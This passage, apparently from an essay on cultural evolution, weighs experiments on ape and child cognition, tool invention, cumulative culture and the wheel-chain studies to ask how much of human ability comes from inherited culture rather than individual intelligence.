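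Language may also affect how people understand other minds. Someone with false-belief understanding knows that another person can believe something untrue and will act on it. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested deaf users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf pupils began to create in the late 1970s. Eight had learned its earliest form, and ten from a later group had learned a fuller version. Scientific American describes a picture task in which one boy hides a toy under a bed and leaves, and another boy moves it. Participants then choose the picture that shows where the first boy looks when he comes back.

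Adults who had learned only the early form used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they failed to show false-belief understanding. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years and found that those whose language developed also improved in this understanding. The participants were adults and adolescents with years of social experience, so this is good evidence that watching other people is not enough to develop it. The study does not separate the effect of grammar or vocabulary from the effect of the conversations that better language makes possible.

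Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four adult homesigners. Each participant chose the fullest of three plates of biscuits and discovered that the biscuits were fake. Later, for a small cash reward, the participant predicted which plate a newcomer would choose. A similar test used a matchbox with a key inside. No homesigner passed either test, though all four could tell what a person across a table saw.

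But only four of the eight unschooled hearing adults passed the biscuit test, and three passed the matchbox test. They had spoken Spanish all their lives, so language did not guarantee success, and the tests may partly measure familiarity with schooling or puzzles. The groups were also very small. If being a homesigner made no difference, all four passes on the biscuit test would still be among the hearing adults by chance about one time in seven. Deaf participants may also have assumed that a hearing person already knew about the trick, because hearing people often know things that they do not.

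Other research on deaf people is mixed. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children with delayed language were late to understand false belief, even on tasks that required very little language. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* reports that neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted young deaf adults' scores on more advanced skills, such as understanding beliefs about beliefs. Language probably helps people understand false belief, but the number experiments are firmer evidence that homesigners lack something other people inherit.

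### Inventing tools without instruction

Homesigners have to manage without a language in every part of life. In tool experiments, researchers withhold only the knowledge of how to do one task, and can watch what people invent without it.

In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) gave adults a problem that required a sharp edge. Each participant spent four hours alone with a granite block, a river cobble, a glass hemisphere and a box whose door was tied shut with rope. Nobody told them to make a tool. Of the 28 participants, 25 had never seen anyone make a stone tool. All 25 started striking the materials together in ways that early toolmakers probably used, and 22 made and used a cutting tool without further help.

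Participants took about 36 minutes on average to break off a usable edge, after trying roughly 18 other things, such as hitting or untwisting the rope. Two of them had never heard of stone tools, and they made their first cutting tools after 21 and 23 minutes. Earlier experimenters had found that people learn to knap better with teaching, and had concluded that the first toolmakers, some 2.6 million years ago, must have copied one another. Snyder and colleagues' result undermines that conclusion, because individuals may still be able to discover a skill that improves with teaching.

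The experiment does not show what a person without culture would do. The researchers supplied glass, which breaks into sharp flakes, and a rope that obviously needed cutting. The participants had used knives and scissors all their lives, so they already knew what an edge was for, though they had to discover how to make one. Of the 25 participants, 22 had also seen stone tools. They had one problem to solve, while Franklin's men had to find food, shelter and warmth all at once.

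Young children have had less time to learn from others. In *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, Reindl, Beck and colleagues (2016) tested 50 children aged 26 to 41 months using 12 games based on how wild apes use tools. Each child played four of the games, with one to three minutes for each. In one game, a child could use a stick to push balls of modelling clay out of a tube, and in another, to fetch paint from a tube.

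The children used the tool appropriately in 66% of trials and solved the problem in 32%. In each of 11 games, at least eight children found the right use. They failed at nut-cracking, as did Neadle and colleagues' captive chimpanzees. Only one of the 15 children given a clay hammer and a plastic nut used the hammer correctly, and the nut did not break. Weak hands or short time limits may explain some of the other failures, since many children had the right idea but could not complete the task.

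*A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* explains that if children in different cultures produce the same behaviour without a demonstration, it is more likely to reflect people's general abilities than one society's toys and games. Reindl, Tennie and colleagues (2022), in *Young children spontaneously invent three different types of associative tool use behaviour*, found that preschoolers can also invent ways of using two or more tools together.

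In all these games, the experimenter handed the child something that would work. The hook task adds the difficult step of making it. A child has to use a straight pipe cleaner to lift a small bucket by its handle from the bottom of a tall tube. Young children seldom think of bending the pipe cleaner into a hook, although they can usually make one after an adult has shown them how. They have the strength and dexterity, so the hard part is thinking of the hook.

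### Why the baseline is hard to find

People without instruction can do more than Tomasello's picture of the islander suggests. They can make sharp flakes within an hour and create gestures to communicate with their families, and even two-year-olds find uses for sticks. But they reach their limits early. Healthy adults did not devise counting, and experienced Arctic hunters did not recreate the kayak. These findings support the cultural niche account's claim that individuals cannot invent most of what they use. They do not show whether an islander would be much cleverer than an ape, because none of the people studied grew up in an islander's isolation.

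The two kinds of evidence are also biased in opposite directions. The evidence from neglected children probably underestimates what a person could do alone, because neglect harmed them in ways unrelated to missing knowledge. The evidence from the toolmaking adults overestimates it, because they had spent their lives among manufactured objects. A person's actual ability presumably lies between the two estimates, but that range is very wide.

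Newborn babies have absorbed little culture, but they can do so little that researchers have almost nothing to test. By the time children can solve problems with tools, adults have been shaping their behaviour for years, often without noticing. Many parents imitate their babies' expressions, for example. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that such experiences teach babies to imitate, whereas Tomasello thinks that imitation is mainly a biological adaptation. If Heyes is right, a child without culture would lack both the knowledge people learn from others and one of the main abilities they use to learn it.

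Subtracting what people have learned from what they can do does not leave a fixed quantity of brainpower. Someone who can count uses that skill to solve new problems, and the solutions look like the product of individual intelligence. Comparison with the homesigners, who grew up without counting, reveals part of what it contributes. But no human group has ever raised its children without culture, so researchers have no healthy population in which to observe what a human brain does without it.

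## Human and ape abilities compared

Researchers can compare apes with young children, who have absorbed less culture than adults. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) did this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* to choose between two hypotheses. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain improves memory, learning and inference of every kind, so children should outdo apes on all sorts of tasks. Herrmann and colleagues favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and that they develop most other adult abilities by using those skills. If so, young children should beat apes at social tasks but not yet at physical ones.

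### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 from African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 from a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant took 16 tests over several days, for a total of three to five hours. Ten tests were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward after it was moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach something. The six social tests included learning a solution from a demonstration, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

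| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The equal scores on the physical tests favour the cultural account because a toddler's brain is already more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. If the extra tissue made people better at reasoning in general, the children should have scored at least somewhat higher on those tests. Instead, they were ahead in the skills that let them learn from other people. On this reading, human adults surpass apes at arithmetic and engineering largely because they have spent years learning from others.

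However, the physical averages depend partly on one of the ten tests, a single trial with a stick that 74% of the chimpanzees but only 23% of the children passed. Without it, the physical scores would be about 73% for the children and 67% for the chimpanzees. The children did better on the other three causality tests, such as inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Pinker's cognitive niche account fairly well. They suggest that the ability evolved for understanding minds and only later extended to objects, but their data cannot show which came first.

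The social average also depends heavily on the social learning test. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. That is still a large lead, and the social learning test is the one most relevant to culture. However, the chimpanzees did not do poorly on every social task, since they pointed to a hidden reward as well as the children did.

### Objections to the comparison

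The children were two years old, while the chimpanzees averaged ten and were much closer to maturity. A species with more general ability that develops slowly might well match chimpanzees at two and surpass them later. Herrmann and colleagues chose young children to avoid the effects of schooling, which testing older children would have reintroduced. Even the toddlers had been talking for about a year, so they had already absorbed some culture.

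A human also tested every participant, so only the apes had to learn from and communicate with another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tests found no significant difference between human and ape partners. They also measured how readily participants approached unfamiliar people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness did not predict their social scores. Nervousness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the tests may still reward familiarity with human signals. Dogs, which have no cumulative culture, do better than chimpanzees on such social tests and worse on physical ones, presumably because people have bred them to live with humans.

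The children and chimpanzees also had different upbringings. The children lived in families, and a parent sat with them during the tests. Many of the chimpanzees came from Ngamba Island in Uganda, a sanctuary whose residents are mainly victims of the bushmeat trade (Horner and Whiten, 2005, *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*). A general handicap would have lowered the chimpanzees' scores on the physical tests as well, so rearing can explain the results only if it harmed social skills in particular, as early separation from a mother might.

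A more serious problem is that the tests may be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result. Yet chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, as Boyd and colleagues point out. If the tests miss that difference, they could also miss one between chimpanzees and children. The results are good evidence that human toddlers are unusually good at learning from people, but weaker evidence that they are no better than chimpanzees at anything else.

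### A puzzle box in three stages

Herrmann and colleagues did not test whether their subjects could build on earlier solutions, which cumulative culture requires. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a modest reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and release a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The animals could earn carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could earn increasingly attractive stickers.

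Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the last of three stages within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and four more reached the second stage. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours, though two reached the second. Dean and colleagues also trained one female in each of four other chimpanzee groups to solve all three stages, but having her as a model barely improved the other chimpanzees' performance.

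The children worked on the box together. They gave each other spoken instructions 23 times and rewards 215 times, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did neither. Every child who finished had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied what others did. Seven of the eight children who solved nothing had none of this help. Dean and colleagues found no sign that theft, bullying by dominant animals or contentment with the first reward had held the chimpanzees back. They conclude that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity.

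The correlations don't establish that conclusion. Children in a successful group see more solutions and have friends with more stickers to give away, so success could cause some of the support as well as result from it. Dean and colleagues dismiss this possibility because the child who gives help is not the child who receives it. But both children belong to the same group, and the 15 finishers came from only five of the eight groups.

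There was also no test of what a child could do alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues ran one in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning* (2020) and found that children can reach the final stage without social support. The box therefore satisfies a definition of cumulative culture based on repeated improvement, but not the stronger one that requires a result beyond any individual's reach. The finding also makes it harder to say whether the children beat the chimpanzees because they learned better from each other or because they were better at opening boxes on their own.

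Horner, who had studied imitation in chimpanzees, objected to others' interpretation of the chimpanzees' failure. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, she said that chimpanzees can imitate and help each other, and that there is suggestive evidence that they teach nut-cracking. She accepted that humans are much better at cumulative culture but did not think the data show that chimpanzees entirely lack it.

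### Copying useless steps

Horner and Whiten's experiment showed that chimpanzees can imitate, and that they do so more selectively than children. A person used a stick to get a reward from a box. She first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where a barrier blocked it, and then into a hole in the front, where it reached the reward. The experiment used an opaque box and a clear one, which let observers see the barrier.

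The participants were 12 chimpanzees aged two to six and 16 children aged three and four. Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step, putting the stick in the top hole for a median of 59% of insertions. When they moved on to the clear box, the figure fell to 6%. Those that started with the clear box rarely used the top hole, and this didn't change when they moved on to the opaque one. The children put the stick in the top hole for 71% to 80% of insertions, whichever box they had and whichever came first. They did this even though the experimenter had left the room and had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker.

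Children of that age understand enough about causes to recognize unnecessary steps. Horner and Whiten suggest that they pay more attention to a person's actions than to the results, and that they assume whatever an adult does deliberately must have a purpose. In an earlier experiment by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out a mistaken step when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it.

The chimpanzees' behaviour was more intelligent with this box, but a learner who drops every step that seems pointless will also drop useful steps whose purpose is hard to see. The archer in Boyd and colleagues' example got his better bow by copying features he did not understand. Copying everything wastes some effort but preserves techniques that a more selective learner would lose. The cultural niche account would predict the children's behaviour, although one box cannot show how much this habit contributed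 to human success.

### The dispute over chimpanzee memory

Another experiment seemed to put a chimpanzee ahead of adult humans in basic mental ability. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa tested three chimpanzee mothers and their young, all of which could touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in the correct order. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared briefly at random positions before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

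A young male chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, which is too brief for him to look around the screen. Nine university students did much worse at that speed. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

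But the students had only one session each, while Ayumu had practiced extensively. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both matched him. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, trained two students, who substantially outperformed him. These four people are enough to refute the claim that humans cannot match Ayumu at the task. Ayumu was also not typical of chimpanzees, since his mother Ai scored below the students' average.

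Researchers still disagree about chimpanzee working memory in general. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the experiments and estimated that chimpanzees can hold about two items, compared with the traditional figure of seven for human adults. They consider chimpanzees comparable to children of four or five. A researcher who tested chimpanzees himself argues that their working memory closely resembles ours in The Conversation article *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*.

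Part of the disagreement concerns the human figure. Read and colleagues mention a rival estimate that people can hold only four items in mind and reach seven by using memory strategies such as grouping. Many people learn these strategies from others, so the figure of seven may partly reflect culture. Even a difference between two items and four could matter a great deal to someone planning a tool with several parts.

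### Larger brains and longer childhoods

Human brains are about three times the size of great apes' brains, and estimates of the number of neurons give a similar ratio. Humans also take longer to grow up. Young chimpanzees find most of their own food soon after weaning, at about five, whereas teenagers in foraging societies still depend on adults for food.

These differences keep the brainpower account plausible because both are biologically demanding. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, and *The lemur baseline* describes the usual assumption that a larger brain must bring cognitive benefits to offset this. Better memory and planning are obvious candidates. Read and colleagues cite evidence that human working memory keeps growing until puberty or shortly afterwards, and that people with more of it tend to reason better. Such an advantage would be small or absent in a two-year-old and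 large in an adult, so equal scores at two and a half do not rule it out.

The cultural account can explain the same facts. A species that lives by inherited knowledge needs a brain large enough to store it and a childhood long enough to learn it, so both would be useful even if people were no better than apes at inventing things. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the brain's size why natural selection enlarged it. Nor can they find out by testing older children, because children's brains mature during the same years in which they absorb most of their culture.

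### Skills that animals learn but do not invent

Until recently, sceptics could argue that apes have no cumulative culture because a lone ape could invent every skill in an ape tradition. The University of St Andrews' *Do as I do* (2024) calls this the zone of latent solutions hypothesis. It holds that companions may draw an ape's attention to a problem, but the ape works out the solution for itself. A field experiment described in Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use* had already cast some doubt on this view. Researchers gave wild chimpanzees stones for cracking nuts, and none used them, although a nearby community regularly cracked nuts.

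*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* presents a more direct challenge. In its experiment, some chimpanzees learned from a trained demonstrator how to solve a puzzle that none had solved alone. A similar study of bees, by Bridges, Chittka and colleagues, appeared at the same time, according to Scimex's *Chimps can learn to solve puzzles by watching each other*. Bumblebees had to move one tab on a box and then push another to reach sugar water, and no bee worked this out alone. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step, but about a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

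Both experiments show animals learning a skill that their companions had failed to invent, which meets part of the stronger definition of cumulative culture. But failing to invent a skill in three months does not prove that no chimpanzee could. More importantly, humans designed the boxes and trained the first animals to open them, so neither experiment shows a population making one improvement and then adding another.

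The chimpanzee result also seems to conflict with Dean and colleagues' finding that trained demonstrators made little difference. The experiments used different boxes, and the chimpanzees in the later one had months to learn, so chimpanzees may be able to pass on difficult skills, but slowly and unreliably. If so, the shortage of inventors may limit their culture as much as poor copying does, a possibility that favours the brainpower account more than the puzzle-box result first appeared to.

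Van Leeuwen, who led the 2024 chimpanzee study, calls it "only one study" in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics*. He says that humans are much more inclined than chimpanzees to learn from each other, including behaviour with no apparent purpose. He suspects that the main reasons for the difference between human and chimpanzee culture lie elsewhere.

Together with the pigeons whose routes improved over generations, the experiments make it hard to maintain that accumulation of any kind is uniquely human. Human accumulation then seems to differ more in being open-ended, meaning that one invention keeps making others possible with no final stage in sight. This distinction is reasonable, but no puzzle box can test it, because a box has a last stage that its designer already knows. It also leaves the original dispute unsettled, because human culture might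 be open-ended either because people copy well enough to keep what they have or because they are clever enough to see what else they could do with it.

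## Copying versus causal understanding in the making of technology

A technique is causally opaque to someone who cannot tell, by watching it or thinking it through, which of its steps matter or why. Opacity is often partial. For example, a bow-maker may know that a thicker bow shoots harder but not how thick it can be before the wood breaks. If people usually understand why their tools and customs work, individual reasoning probably played a large part in producing them. If they often don't, good technology can also come from copying and selection, as the cultural niche account claims.

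### Bitter manioc and Fijian food taboos

Henrich's best-known example is bitter manioc, a root crop from South America. The roots contain a compound that releases cyanide when an enzyme in the plant breaks it down. Among the Tukanoan peoples of the Colombian Amazon, women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink but let the starch and fibre stand for about two more days before baking them.

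The routine works through chemistry that a cook cannot see. Grating breaks the plant's cells, so the enzyme can reach the compound. Washing carries much of the poison into the liquid, and boiling that liquid drives the poison off. The wait gives the enzyme time to work on what remains in the pulp, and baking removes more of the cyanide. If a cook only boiled the roots, they would taste less bitter and nobody would fall ill that day, but the harm from small doses would build up over years. A sensible experimenter might well therefore drop the slow steps. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites Henrich's conclusion that people pass on the method effectively without knowing the reasons for various steps.

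Boyd and colleagues give a second example, from Fiji, where many of the sea creatures people eat contain toxins that are particularly dangerous in pregnancy. Taboos forbid women to eat these species while pregnant or breastfeeding, and this reduces fish poisoning. Women in the same communities keep the same taboos but give quite different explanations for them, and they tell each other little beyond the taboos. They tend to learn the taboos from prestigious women.

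Both examples show that people can preserve a useful practice without understanding it. They are weaker evidence about how the practices began, which nobody recorded. Fish poisoning often causes symptoms within hours, so somebody may once have connected an illness with a meal, and later generations may have kept the rule after forgetting the reason for it. Early manioc growers may have noticed that washing and waiting removed more of the bitterness.

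### How a design could improve without insight

Boyd and colleagues' argument covers the origin of such practices as well as their survival. It runs as follows:

1. Foragers face many problems that most of them could not solve from their own observations, because the useful clues are rare or the problem is too complex.
2. Small changes to a working design are more likely to improve it than large ones.
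3. People can copy whoever does well without knowing which features matter, as the archer did with his uncle's bow.
4. Repeated over many generations, this produces designs that no individual could have invented and that their users may not understand.

The claim about small changes comes from the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who made it about genetic adaptation. Unless a bow is already the best possible, about half of all very small random changes will improve it, whereas a large random change will nearly always make it worse. If 20 bow-makers each make one small random change, the chance that none of them improves the bow is about one in a million, so the next generation will almost certainly have a better bow to copy.

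However, the next generation also has to recognise the better bow. That is easy if one bow clearly shoots farther than another. The better way of preparing manioc is much harder to recognise, because the harm takes years to appear and a healthy household differs from a sick one in many ways besides its cooking. Boyd and colleagues require only a reliable statistical link between the feature and the success, but a learner who knows a few dozen households may not be able to detect a weak link. Selective copying therefore explains the bow more easily than manioc preparation, although manioc is the more striking case of opacity.

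There is better evidence that learners copy without asking for reasons. According to anthropological studies cited by Boyd and colleagues, older people in many societies discourage children's questions and rarely explain what they are doing. Children in puzzle-box experiments tend to copy useless steps, which fits this pattern.

### The case for causal reasoning

Pinker gives individuals a much more active part. He writes that their tools and tricks "arise by mental design", and that people test and adjust them within their own lifetimes. If he is right, an inventor imagines what a change to a bow would do rather than making changes at random. A learner with the same ability can work out which features of a successful archer probably matter, so she need not copy everything.

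One of Boyd and colleagues' own examples partly supports each side. Inuit hunters in West Greenland could not use guns from their kayaks, which veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak by trailing a line behind it, but this failed. He then fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by how poor their copies were, they hid them below the waterline and found that a hidden plate kept the kayak steady enough for shooting. Further small improvements over the next 50 years produced the modern kayak keel.

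The crucial step was an accident, and most of the hunters who improved the keel were copying somebody else. But Reimer had identified the problem, looked for solutions, and seen that a device from a very different vessel might help. A process that made only small random changes to kayaks would have taken much longer to produce a rudder.

According to the accounts that Stout and Hecht group under "individual cognition", greater intelligence helps people invent things and also master more complex ideas and skills that others have invented. On this view, social learning uses many of the same abilities as solving a problem alone, so good copying depends partly on good reasoning.

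The philosopher Kim Sterelny also criticised Boyd's position, in a comment in Boyd's book *A Different Kind of Animal* (2018). Sterelny accepts that people depend heavily on inherited knowledge, but he doubts that they usually adapt without understanding what they are doing. His doubt is most persuasive for skills such as tracking, where every hunt is different and a fixed routine would soon fail. It is less persuasive for a food taboo, which a woman can follow without knowing anything about toxins.

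*Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* similarly argues that bow hunting requires people to understand that a bent branch stores energy that can propel an arrow. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain most of the bow's design. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short bows, which bend sharply and break easily. They made the bows thin from front to back, wide near the centre and tapered towards the tips, and lashed a web of sinew to the back to take the strain. An archer can understand the principle of the bow without knowing how these features affect each other.

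Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood looked for this kind of knowledge among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who depend on bows. They interviewed skilled bow-makers and compared their beliefs about trade-offs in bow design with results from experiments and engineering research. *Cultural evolution (2021)*, a commentary on the study, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. Partial understanding may still have guided many of the improvements. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), the team next planned to study which aspects of the bow its makers understand, and whether they learned these from experience, teaching or observation.

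### The wheel experiment

Interviews with living bow-makers cannot reveal what their ancestors understood while the bow was improving. In 2019 Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi published an experiment that measured both a device's performance and its makers' understanding of it. Students in Lille, in northern France, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, allowing 20,736 arrangements.

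The wheel's speed depends on two effects. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to set spinning, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start by raising its centre of mass. The fastest wheels balance the two.

The students worked in chains of five. Each had five trials, and everyone after the first in the chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Their pay depended partly on how well the next person did, so they had a reason to pass on good wheels. Afterwards they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Five pairs tested each principle.

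In 14 such chains, the average speed on the final trial rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The descent time fell from about 29 seconds to 25, and the best possible time was a little over 23. Scores on the test of understanding did not improve, averaging 4.60 out of ten for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, each student could also write a short theory for the next, but the wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, while 32 received one about a single principle and 18 received something irrelevant. A partial explanation can stop a learner from discovering the rest. People who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, probably because they built only wheels that fitted the theory and never saw what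 different ones would do.

The experiment shows that a design can approach its best form without a matching rise in test scores, but it gave the students a lot of help. They learned each wheel's exact speed, so they could easily tell which was best. They also had useful intuitions from the start and mostly tried sensible arrangements, which Derex and colleagues say certainly sped up the improvement. Neither condition gave one person all 25 trials, so the chains might have done no better than one persistent student. The result therefore does not show that culture produced something beyond an individual's reach.

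### The technical-reasoning reply

The psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon doubted that understanding had stayed flat. They think cumulative technology depends on technical reasoning, the ability to reason without words about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to new situations. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by a member of the team, explains the flaw they suspected in the test. For each pair of wheels, the students could choose the first wheel, the second or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. Someone who expected each answer to be right equally often would choose "no difference" about a third of the time and lose those points, however well they understood the wheel.

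The Lyon team rebuilt the apparatus and wrote two new tests of 24 questions. Each question had four options, and "no difference" was not one of them. The team also tested a control group that had never used the wheel. Wheel speed again rose along the chains, but this time understanding rose too. People who worked on the wheel without inheriting anything also understood it better than people who had not worked on it.

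These results weaken the claim that understanding does not grow as technology improves, but they do not show that better understanding made the wheels faster. The faster wheels may have come first, since someone who inherits a fast wheel can study it and learn why it is fast.

*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a further experiment in which participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. The device still improved, understanding increased, and the designs gradually converged. The paper concludes that people used technical reasoning to reconstruct good solutions from incomplete evidence. Participants must have reconstructed the designs to some extent, since they had no complete design to copy. But convergence is weak evidence for reasoning in particular. As Derex notes in *Human cumulative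 culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, groups also converge when they optimise paper aeroplanes and spaghetti towers, and any process that keeps the better attempts should approach the same best design.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg. Six chains followed the original procedure with written theories. In another six, the experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked. In the last six, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Speeds rose as before in all three conditions, but scores on the ten pairs of wheels increased only slightly.

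Högberg and colleagues also graded the written theories from 0 to 4. The grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs correlated with neither theory grades nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the ten-pair test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them.

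They are probably right about the test, but the written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Participants read the previous person's theory before writing their own, and people can repeat a good explanation without understanding it. Theories and wheels also both improved along the chains, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Högberg and colleagues also kept comparing their results with the earlier experiments as they collected data, and stopped when more participants no longer changed the results, which makes the agreement with those experiments somewhat less impressive.

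In all three experiments, wheels get faster as people inherit them, but the experiments differ mainly in how they measure what the builders know. The results suggest that builders learn something about the wheel but still understand it poorly when it is nearly as fast as it can be.

### Generating, choosing and reconstructing

The disagreement arises partly because people can use intelligence at different points in a cultural process. Someone has to generate a new variant, others have to choose which variant to copy, and each learner has to reconstruct whatever they could not see or remember.

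Generating variants takes little intelligence when small changes to a working design will do, but it takes more when an inventor has to bring in something from outside the design. Derex gives the example of fixing a stone point to a spear. Natural glue has no obvious use by itself, but becomes valuable to people who already have wooden spears and stone tools. Someone still has to spend time and effort making the parts work together, and most random attempts would produce a worse spear. The wheel experiment could not test this kind of invention, because the students could only move weights along spokes.

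Choosing can be almost effortless when a screen displays the speed of every wheel, but outside the laboratory people have to judge when to trust their own observations and when to follow custom. In Boyd and colleagues' model, an individual acts on a clue if it seems reliable enough to pass a threshold and otherwise copies others. If a problem is hard and good clues are rare, natural selection favours a high threshold, so most people copy most of the time. They therefore also adopt bad customs, as long as these are not plainly false or harmful. Copying prestigious people may even lead them to risk their lives on icy mountains.

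How easily people can work out the way an object was made depends on how much the finished object reveals. Stout and Hecht report that people can improve paper aeroplanes and spaghetti towers over generations after seeing only the finished products, but may need to copy the actions for harder tasks. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports similar success with baskets. It argues that someone who found a discarded simple tool could work out how its owner had made it, but that this becomes increasingly implausible as artefacts become more opaque. A baked manioc cake, for example, gives no sign that the starch stood for two days.

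Even people who watch the whole process may have to work out part of it themselves. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* reports that brain areas associated with technical reasoning were active in scans of people watching others make tools or teach toolmaking. This suggests that observers think about how a tool works as they watch, although it does not prove that they need to do so to learn.

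Cultural accumulation therefore requires more intelligence than the boldest statements of the cultural account suggest. Boyd and colleagues write that copying and recombination can build complex adaptations without any intelligence "save that required to distinguish among more- and less-successful teachers". That may be enough for a food taboo, which a learner can copy exactly, but not for stone knapping, in which a novice must rediscover much of the skill through practice. On the other side, Derex objects in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far* that Osiurak and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud neglect the time and energy people would need to acquire skills without special abilities for learning from others. Someone who could work out any one step of building a kayak might not live long enough to work out all of them.

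### Where explicit understanding matters most

A copied routine works only while conditions stay much the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who know why a technique works can adapt it when materials or surroundings change. Portuguese traders, for example, took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian routine for detoxifying it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of the continent. Someone who knew the chemistry could have devised a new routine to suit local tools and foods.

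Modern science relies on causal understanding far more than foraging does, because science often leads to devices that nobody has yet built. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but they had no practical use for electricity. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied that electrical disturbances should travel through space as waves, and Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the late 1880s. Nobody could have invented radio by copying the best existing one, because none existed. Someone who knew the mechanics of the Lille wheel could also calculate the best arrangement of its weights without rolling it.

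Scientists still rely on copying and trial and error. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s without knowing how it worked, and researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Scientists also accept most of what they know from other people without checking it. But explicit theories help them predict which variants are worth trying, and often let them judge the results much sooner. A chemist can measure the cyanide left in a batch of manioc within a day, while an Amazonian cook would have had to wait years to see the harm.

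## What genetic evolution had to supply

If accumulated culture accounts for most human capability, natural selection had less to build. It needed to produce a brain that could learn to make a kayak from people who already knew how, rather than one that could work it out alone. In its simplest form, the claim is that evolution mainly had to produce a good imitator, which would also be relevant to how hard AGI is to build. But if imitation is so useful, it is puzzling that only one lineage of apes developed complex technology.

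### Why good imitators spread with difficulty

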